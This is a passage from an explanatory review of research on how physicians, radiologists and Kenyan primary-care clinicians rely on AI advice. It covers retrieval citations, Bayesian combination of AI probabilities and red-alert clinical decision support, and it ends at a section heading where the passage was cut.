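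Chanda and colleagues tried to make physicians judge the passages by their content. They withheld the names of the guidelines and textbook, and highlighted the relevant sentences using a model that was not given CORA's answer. Above every rating, they reminded physicians to judge support for the answer separately from whether they believed it.

### Both errors in the same physicians

With CORA, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 physicians was less accurate with it.

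RAIR, the rate of switching to right advice after a wrong first answer, was 64.3% (110 of 171 cases). RSR, the rate of keeping a right answer against wrong advice, was 64.6% (31 of 48). So physicians gave up their own answer in 64% of these cases when CORA was right and 35% when it was wrong. They were better at telling good advice from bad than participants without highlighting in the hotel-review experiment, who switched at nearly the same rate whether the advice was right or wrong.

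The two rates are almost identical, but underreliance was much more common. Physicians missed right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. (The other six lost answers are odd. The counts imply that CORA had agreed with the physician, who changed the answer anyway.)

The counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. Physicians closed about 70% of the gap between their unaided score and CORA's, but they would have scored higher by copying all of its answers.

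As in the AI-second trial, no group reconsidered its answers without AI, but some evidence suggests that a second look alone did little. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong, the physician never found the right answer on the second attempt. Those questions may have been harder than the rest, and the wrong advice may have kept physicians from correcting themselves. Still, if a second look alone often corrected errors, physicians should have corrected a few of the 44.

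### When a source seemed to support the answer

The averages change completely once the cases are divided by how the physician rated the sources.

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

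When a source seemed supportive, physicians switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases where it was right and 65% (15 of 23) where it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When no source seemed supportive, they resisted nearly all the wrong advice but also rejected 33 of 50 right answers. The overall rate of about 64% obscures the fact that the same physicians relied on CORA too much when a source seemed supportive and too little when none did.

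It was reasonable to pay attention to the sources. Three physicians judged whether any source supported CORA's answer to each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues took the majority view. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 questions with support (92.9%) and 25 of the 38 without (65.8%).

The same figures show why the cue fails as a safeguard. CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and on 11 of them most physicians thought a source supported the answer. A cue can be right 93% of the time and still accompany nearly half of the errors, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. In the disagreements in the table's first column, CORA was right in 121 and the physician in 23, so following supported advice was usually right, but physicians needed some other way to recognize the 23 exceptions.

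A citation is also not an independent check on the answer, because the model chose the answer after reading the cited passages. If it misreads a passage, the physician sees that same passage cited as evidence. Suppose a question asks which treatment to try first, and a passage accurately states that a certain drug works well for the condition. The passage is on topic but does not establish that the drug should come first. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often missed this difference between a relevant source and one that proves the answer. The physicians also had little time to notice it, since the session was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question, including the ratings.

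A source could truly support an answer marked wrong, because exam answers go out of date and some are open to dispute. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no source could have done so. If a current guideline contradicted the official answer, a physician who switched had read the source correctly but was still marked wrong. It is unclear how many of the 15 harmful switches were like this, but with so few, even three or four would matter.

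### Whether the sources changed physicians' minds

The abstract reports that physicians' resistance "fell" from 92% to 34.8% when a wrong answer seemed to have support. But the two figures come from different decisions, and the study did not measure the same decision with and without a supportive source. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had physicians rate the support and did not vary it experimentally.

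Physicians' opinions of CORA's answer may instead have shaped how they rated the passages. A physician who immediately recognizes the answer as right will probably read the passages generously and then switch, while one who is sure of their own answer will look for gaps in the same passages. In both cases the rating would correlate with the decision without having caused it. The reminder to rate support separately may have reduced this problem but can't have removed it. Physicians' agreement about individual passages was also only low to moderate, so the ratings depended partly on who was reading.

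The existing data would allow a partial check. Most questions went to three physicians, so one could use the ratings of two, who didn't know the third's doubts, to predict whether the third switched. If those ratings predicted switching almost as well as the third physician's own, the content of the passages probably explains much of the switching.

The gap between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% intervals are 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. Even these may be too narrow, because they account for several decisions coming from the same physician but not for several coming from the same question. Most questions had three physicians, so the 23 decisions could come from as few as eight questions, and a couple of unusually misleading passages could have a large effect.

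The study also cannot show whether citations do harm overall, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Without citations, physicians might have resisted wrong advice more often, less often, or the same 65% of the time. If the rate were the same, the sources only affected which errors physicians caught. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this. It would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, match only its topic, or contradict it, and with no sources at all.

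### Experiments that add or remove sources

The closest existing experiment found that sources reduced overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional language model. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it listed three links to sources.

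| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Some of that agreement was therefore the participants' own mistake.)

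This is consistent with the dermatology study, because Theta's sources were real and mostly accurate. Anyone who opened a link under a wrong answer had a fair chance of finding the right answer. Those cases resemble the ones in which physicians found no supportive source and kept their own answer 92% of the time. Neither result shows what happens when people are randomly assigned to see a wrong answer with a convincing source.

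Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, whereas the dermatology study required a rating for every passage. In ordinary use, then, many people react to a citation without knowing what the source says. Two large randomized experiments suggest that a citation's presence alone affects trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI search results, some with reference links and some without. Links increased people's trust and their willingness to share the result equally, whether the references were valid or made up.

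Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with no citations, valid citations, or random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust here too, but random ones raised it less than valid ones. That may be because a web address from somebody else's question often looks wrong at a glance, while an invented reference can look plausible. Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

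Neither experiment measured reliance, so neither shows that anyone made a worse decision. Clinicians' opinions of cited answers don't measure reliance either. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows a preview of each source, and preferred UroBot for accuracy, verifiability and trust. Physicians' liking for an answer may be a poor guide to the quality of its sources, since *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found only a weak correlation between their satisfaction with responses and objective measures of citation quality.

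A citation can work better when it shows how the system reached a claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyzes visits to a website. Hovering over a figure, such as the share of shoppers who abandon their carts, brings up the filters and calculations behind it. The paper reports two experiments with 90 participants each. In one, where every claim was right, participants rated claims with these citations as more accurate than claims with no explanation. In the other, where some claims contained planted errors, the citations made participants rate the wrong claims as less accurate.

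These are ratings of accuracy, not decisions, but they count against the idea that citations only persuade. A wrong figure often won't match the calculation shown beside it, but a medical passage is less likely to make an error as obvious, because the reader has to work out what the passage implies.

### Written explanations

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources had a selective effect. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer that already had sources raised agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%, which cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, as when Theta answered "yes" to the Brazil question and then gave population figures that implied "no". Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction.

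Part of the problem may be that people read the explanation instead of the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. Participants considered the evidence the most useful information on the screen whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used it less when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed weak, which helps only if people can recognize a bad explanation.

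The form of the explanation may matter for professionals too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work on 20 cases without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. The gains from a bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and a ranked list of five possibilities (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

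Radiologists seemed most likely to repeat GPT-4's errors when they saw the list. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. They repeated a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% when it came alone, so adding reasoning did not clearly help them reject wrong advice.

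Even the comparison with the list is weak evidence, because each format required a different prompt, and the prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a bare diagnosis and seven with the list, so radiologists in different groups had different mistakes to catch. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this also removes cases where the advice could have made the most difference. A better test would keep the diagnosis the same and vary only the explanation.

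### Stronger models and harder questions

Llama 4 Scout was not a leading model when the dermatologists used it. Chanda and colleagues chose it because clinics can run it on their own computers, which helps keep patient data private. On the 2,207 questions from which they drew the study's sample, CORA was right about 87% of the time with Llama 4 Scout and 93.0% with OpenAI's GPT-5. With GPT-5, CORA would therefore have given the physicians roughly half as many wrong answers.

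A better model would not necessarily have made the wrong answers easier to catch. If it mainly eliminates errors that have no plausible source, the remaining errors will be those with a plausible source, which physicians accepted most often. RSR could then fall while overall accuracy rises. RSR could also rise if a better model is less likely to misread a passage. The study has no data on either possibility.

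The questions favored CORA in other ways. Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of the original set for which the retrieval software classified the material it found as sufficient. Many real queries would have poor sources. The multiple-choice format also kept the right answer on the screen, so a physician who doubted CORA could pick another option without having to think of it. In a clinic, a physician who rejects a diagnosis usually has to come up with a better one.

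Newer models do not reliably provide better citations either. Zhang (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked language models to back up each clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation from reference material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 supplied quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. Full support is a strict standard, since a quotation can support a claim's main point but miss a detail. Still, a physician would see a quotation beside almost every claim, so the quotations would be little help in deciding which claims to check.

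## Radiologists combining their own reading with an AI's probability

The dermatologists could only keep an answer or change it. When an AI gives a probability, a person can also move part of the way towards it, and there is a mathematical rule for how far to move. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists with this rule in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They found that an AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI alone outscored most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as new evidence, although the AI had used the same X-rays. These results come from the August 2026 version of the working paper, which first appeared in 2023.

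### X-rays with and without the AI and the patient's history

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

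The radiologist gave a probability for each possible finding and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (patches in the lungs) and abnormalities around the heart and central chest.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It is a poor guide to what current systems can do. It was not given the patient's history, and the radiologists knew this because they had to answer a question about it correctly before they could start. They had also seen the AI's predictions for 50 example X-rays.

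Most participants worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. To see how each person's estimates changed, the researchers had 68 participants read the same X-rays with and without the AI. Thirty-three of them waited at least two weeks before reading a patient's X-rays again, so that they would forget the earlier prediction. The other 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then the same 50 with it.

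Most of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

### More information and no more accuracy

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients by how likely they were to have a finding. It gave a random patient with the finding a higher probability than a random patient without it 85% of the time. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own estimates did so 88% of the time, so each contained information the other lacked.

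The 78% figure depends heavily on the choice of panel. When the researchers used the other participants' readings as the standard, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists. That standard may favor habits the participants shared, but the result still makes it less certain that the AI is better than most radiologists.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates were about 18% closer to the AI's than when they couldn't. But their estimates were hardly any closer to the panel's verdict, which they had missed by an average of 22.6 percentage points with the X-ray alone. Seeing the patient's history reduced that distance by 4%. Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result.

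Average accuracy barely changed because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped when they had been unsure and hurt when they had been confident that a finding was absent. A radiologist who used the predictions correctly would not do worse with them in any of these groups, because they could ignore an uninformative prediction.

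### How far a second opinion should move the first

The rule for revising a probability is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 0.25. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the evidence among patients who have the condition divided by its frequency among patients who don't. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the patient has the condition, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

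Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 30%, then sees that the AI's prediction is also 30%.

1. The radiologist's own odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.
2. For a patient about whom nothing is known, the odds are 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.18. The AI's prediction raises them to 0.43, so its likelihood ratio is 0.43 / 0.18 = 2.4.
3. Multiplying the radiologist's odds by this ratio gives 0.43 × 2.4 = 1.03, or a probability of 51%.

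If two estimates of 30% rest on separate evidence, it is correct to combine them into 51%, even though that is higher than either. Each estimate is twice the usual 15%, so each is a reason for concern. If the AI had analyzed a blood test that the radiologist had not seen, 51% would be about right.

The AI looked at the same image, though, so one faint shadow may have produced both estimates. To avoid counting the shadow twice, the radiologist needs the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction among patients whose risk the radiologist had already put at 30%. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such patients, 300 have the condition. The AI predicted about 30% for 45 of those 300 (15%) and for 140 of the other 700 (20%). The corrected ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, which lowers the odds to 0.32 and the probability to 24%. Counting the patients directly gives the same answer, since 45 of the 185 with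 this prediction have the condition.

The correction reverses the direction of the change. A prediction of 30% is worrying for an average patient but mildly reassuring for one whose X-ray already looks this suspicious, because the AI would often have given a higher figure if the patient had the condition.

### Two errors in using the AI's prediction

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two opinions with this equation:

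log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds without AI)

Here b is the weight on the AI's information and d is the weight on the radiologist's own. A perfect reasoner would set both weights to 1 and use the likelihood ratio that corrects for overlap between the two sources. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. A model in which radiologists used the uncorrected ratio fitted the data significantly better than models in which they corrected it. The researchers call the low weight on the AI's information "automation neglect" and the missing correction "signal dependence neglect".

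The table applies these errors to the invented radiologist, who starts at 30% and, for simplicity, gives their own opinion full weight. It also includes a second possible prediction, 3%, which the AI gave for 30 of the 300 patients with the condition and 280 of the 700 without it.

| How the radiologist combines the opinions | AI predicts 30% | AI predicts 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 24% | 10% |
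| Too little weight on the AI (b = 0.26) | 28% | 23% |
| Ignoring the overlap | 51% | 7% |
| Both errors | 35% | 21% |

Giving the AI too little weight is partial underreliance. When the AI predicts 3%, the radiologist should lower their estimate to 10% but stops at 23%. They lose some of the AI's benefit, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist who makes only this error never makes a worse decision, given the evidence, than they would have made without the AI. The radiologist's estimate moves in the right direction and never too far, so whenever the AI changes their decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too.

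Ignoring the overlap can do harm by changing what happens to the patient. When the AI predicts 30%, the invented radiologist with both errors raises their estimate to 35% when they should have lowered it to 24%. The median radiologist in the study acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed finding, which means recommending follow-up when the probability is above one third. At that threshold, the AI's prediction leads the invented radiologist to recommend a follow-up that they would not have recommended without it and should not recommend with it.

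The effect resembles overreliance, because the radiologist would have done better without the AI. But the AI's own prediction was also below one third. RSR covers only cases where the AI was wrong and the person was initially right, so it would miss this error.

Giving the AI's probability little weight also limits the error from ignoring the overlap. If the radiologist learned to trust the AI more but still ignored the overlap, their estimate would improve when the AI predicts 3%, falling from 21% towards 7%, but get much worse when it predicts 30%, rising from 35% towards 51%. Someone who can't correct for overlap has good reason to discount the AI somewhat, though probably not by as much as these radiologists did.

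The researchers also checked whether the AI did harm in the cases where this explanation predicts it would. They sorted readings by how the estimate would change if the radiologist ignored the overlap. Changes in error are in percentage points, and a minus sign means an improvement.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI | Change if used correctly |
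|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The actual changes nearly cancel out, which is how a useful AI could leave average accuracy where it was.

### How firm the explanation is

The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own is stronger than the evidence that they favored their own opinion. People's stated probabilities don't always match how often they are right. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' own estimates for this, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI's information and 0.64 for the radiologists' own. The model that assumed radiologists ignored the overlap still fitted best. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs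 after an AI recommendation, gives some support to the other finding, since it also found that people gave the AI too little weight.

The researchers inferred both errors from numbers and did not observe anyone's reasoning. They ruled out one simple alternative, that radiologists fear being blamed for a missed finding and so report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's. Radiologists who did that would never lower an estimate, but these radiologists lowered theirs when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The fitted model predicts the direction of all three changes in the table, but it predicts an improvement of only 1.8 points in the first row, where the actual improvement was 9.5.

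Bayes' rule also helps only if the AI's probabilities match how often it is right. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 newer models on 200 radiology cases. Many of the models gave wrong findings with full confidence. A radiologist who took those figures at face value would reach wrong conclusions even when applying Bayes' rule correctly.

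An AI can also draw radiologists' attention away from evidence it wasn't given. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on average, the patient's history helped radiologists about as much with the AI as without it. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examined the cases where the history should matter most. In those cases, the history brought radiologists' estimates closer to the benchmark when they had no AI prediction. When they saw both the history and the AI's prediction, their estimates ended up further from the benchmark. They also engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

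Some of that loss is reasonable, because a better reading of the image leaves less for the history to add. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as Bayes' rule would justify. This looks like overreliance on the AI, although radiologists otherwise seem to give it too little weight in this task.

### Why the radiologist or the AI alone often does better

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. The choices were the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction.

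When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, radiologists do better with its prediction than without it. But the AI alone does better still, and involving a radiologist costs about $10 per patient. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than the AI, and do best without seeing its prediction. Pairing a radiologist with the AI's prediction is therefore rarely the best choice. For airspace opacity, the best policy involves a radiologist in only 51% of cases even when a missed finding is extremely costly, and in most of those the radiologist works without the AI.

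This follows from the errors radiologists make when they combine the evidence. If they combined it correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since argued that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

The estimated savings may be too optimistic. The analysis considers each finding separately, but a radiologist usually has to check the same X-ray for several. Leaving airspace opacity to the AI saves little if someone still has to open the image and look for a broken rib. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they received only those where the AI's prediction was uncertain. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but leave it out of the analysis.

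### Who gains from the AI

The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed 140 radiologists from the same experiment across 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI, the radiologist who gained most improved by 1.4 points and the one who lost most got worse by 1.3. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse. Without the AI, radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points across all findings.

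Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not help predict which radiologists would benefit. They used all three together to divide the radiologists into a group expected to gain more and a group expected to gain less. The first group improved by 0.07 points and the second by 0.09. Each figure has a margin of about 0.3 either way, so experience could still make a modest difference.

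Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, and the link between lower skill and greater improvement was weak enough to be due to chance. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, a strong but false link appeared because of regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to do badly on the cases they read without the AI looks less skilled, and their score with the AI then looks like a big improvement.

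The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. When the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's probability, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80, their error rose by 16.8 points. AI errors that large were very rare, but the increase suggests that radiologists often failed to recognize even these.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed data from all 227 radiologists and reached a somewhat different conclusion about skill. Martin also considered how closely each radiologist's average confidence matched the share of answers they got right. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than others with a similar match, and radiologists with a closer match gained more than others who were equally accurate. A match one standard deviation closer than average was associated with an extra gain of 0.49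 percentage points in accuracy, about as large as the average gain of 0.52.

The evidence is fragile that people who know how often they are wrong also know better when to listen to an AI, though the idea makes sense. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and neither link was significant among 140 radiologists who probably match Yu and colleagues' sample. A different measure of how well confidence matched accuracy also gave no significant result. And if most of the radiologists were overconfident, those whose confidence matched their accuracy better were, at the same level of accuracy, less confident. They may have gained more because they were readier to defer to an AI that was usually right.

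Experience may protect radiologists against wrong advice without increasing their overall benefit from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This is compatible with the results of Yu and colleagues, who measured the net effect of an AI that was usually close to the panel. An experienced radiologist who resists wrong advice may also resist right advice, and so gain no more overall than a beginner.

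Studies of other scans have not settled whether experience affects how much readers gain from AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior clinicians with AI did worse than senior clinicians with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. But this result compares only final performance, and juniors could still have improved more from a lower starting point.

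Radiologists also differ widely in how they use AI at work. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 of them in a hospital system that was introducing an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Overall, the rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The low weight that Agarwal and colleagues measured may therefore partly reflect how people treat an AI that is new to them.

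## AI advice in working clinics

Nearly all the medical evidence so far comes from written cases or old scans, where no patient was waiting for a decision. Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tested AI advice during real visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians made fewer errors when an AI checked their decisions. But in the first month, clinicians who saw the AI's most serious warnings left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues who never saw the warnings.

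### An AI that checks every visit

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised year and then treat patients without a doctor. In 2024 Penda gave its clinicians a button that sent the patient's record to a language model for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct.

The 2025 version, AI Consult, needs no click. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o checks everything entered so far and returns a color:

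- green for no concerns, shown as a tick
- yellow for a moderate concern, shown as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore
- red for a safety-critical problem, shown as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing

The colors rate the clinician's decision, whereas the lights in the Lahore trial rated the AI's own advice. The clinician can acknowledge a red alert and still change nothing. Because the advice appears unprompted, clinicians can no longer miss it by failing to ask.

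From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The analysis compares 20,589 visits to clinicians who had it with 18,990 visits to clinicians who did not. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but these figures add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

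| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction from March 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

In the later period, AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had this follow-up information for fewer than 40% of visits.

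OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blind grading limit how much this could have biased the result. However, the physicians graded only what clinicians wrote down, and a tool that prompts people to fill gaps in their notes can make a visit look better without changing the care.

### Red alerts left unresolved

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. When a clinician changed the record after an alert, GPT-4o checked it again and usually returned yellow or green if the change had fixed the problem.

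AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert, so showing clinicians the alerts made hardly any difference to how visits ended.

This is good evidence of underreliance, because the alerts were informative. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended in green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. But the physicians saw no serious problem with the diagnosis in more than half of the visits that ended with a red diagnosis alert, so some clinicians may have been right to keep their diagnosis. Red alerts about the choice of tests did not predict errors.

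Some clinicians never had a fair chance to use the advice. Some got alerts late because the system had slowed down. Others usually wrote their notes after seeing the patient, who might already have collected the medicine by the time the alert appeared. Under RAIR, these cases would count as failures to switch, but they are weak evidence of how clinicians judged the advice.

### Coaching and tracking

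In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Skilled users of the tool coached their colleagues, and managers tracked each clinician's left-in-red rate and told them how it compared with their peers'. The comparison surprised many clinicians. Managers also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Meanwhile, engineers had cut the average response time to under three seconds.

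The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were also larger, although the intervals for the two periods overlap. Korom and colleagues plausibly credit active deployment for much of the improvement, but the faster software and clinicians' growing familiarity with the tool may also have contributed.

Clinicians achieved only part of this by responding to alerts. By the end, the first check was red in 35% of visits in the AI group, down from 45%, while the rate in the other group stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to include in a note so that GPT-4o would not mark it red.

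The left-in-red rate has the same weakness as the agreement rate when managers use it as a target. A clinician can lower it by accepting every red alert, including the wrong ones. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have handled every alert well or stopped overriding alerts. Coaching that made clinicians more like the deferential user in the invented example would look like a success on this measure.

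### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many, especially unimportant ones. Penda ran into it while testing AI Consult. Early versions showed a red alert whenever a clinician left out part of the patient's history. The omissions were real, but asking for complete histories would have changed the clinics' work too much, so Penda accepted a looser standard. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of the note while the clinician was still typing it, which could produce another red alert.

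Penda left out some correct advice so that clinicians would be more likely to read the rest. This would lower the model's score on a test that measured only accuracy. Before Penda added a reassuring green tick, clinicians waited after each entry in case an alert was coming.

### How often clinicians followed harmful advice

Korom and colleagues did not measure how often clinicians followed a wrong alert. They found no harm attributed to AI Consult in patient safety reports. But staff file these reports when they notice a problem, so bad advice with no visible consequence would not appear in them.

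Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied the earlier, push-button version in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. They had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In 115 of them (7.8%), the physicians considered some of GPT-4o's advice potentially harmful. Clinicians fully adopted that advice in 25 visits and partly adopted it in 42, together 58% of the 115 visits. The researchers estimate that clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice, and conclude that harmful advice was much more likely to be followed.

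That comparison probably exaggerates overreliance. The researchers audited the 37 cases with major safety concerns and found that most were omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician "adopted" such advice by doing nothing. Acting on beneficial advice usually meant changing the record, and clinicians made no changes in response to GPT-4o in 62% of visits. A habit of leaving the record alone would therefore produce a high adoption figure for harmful advice and a low one for beneficial advice. RSR would exclude the endorsed errors because the clinician's first answer was already wrong.

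The evidence of underreliance is stronger. In 362 visits, clinicians went ahead with a potentially harmful plan although GPT-4o had given them helpful guidance. Some of its mistakes may have made them wary. It once read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95%, which is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. Clinicians in a parallel study at Penda said they trusted the tool somewhat less because some of its advice didn't suit their clinics. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) also examined why clinicians did or did not take up this version, using interviews and other data from 42 Penda staff.

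### A randomized trial in the same clinics

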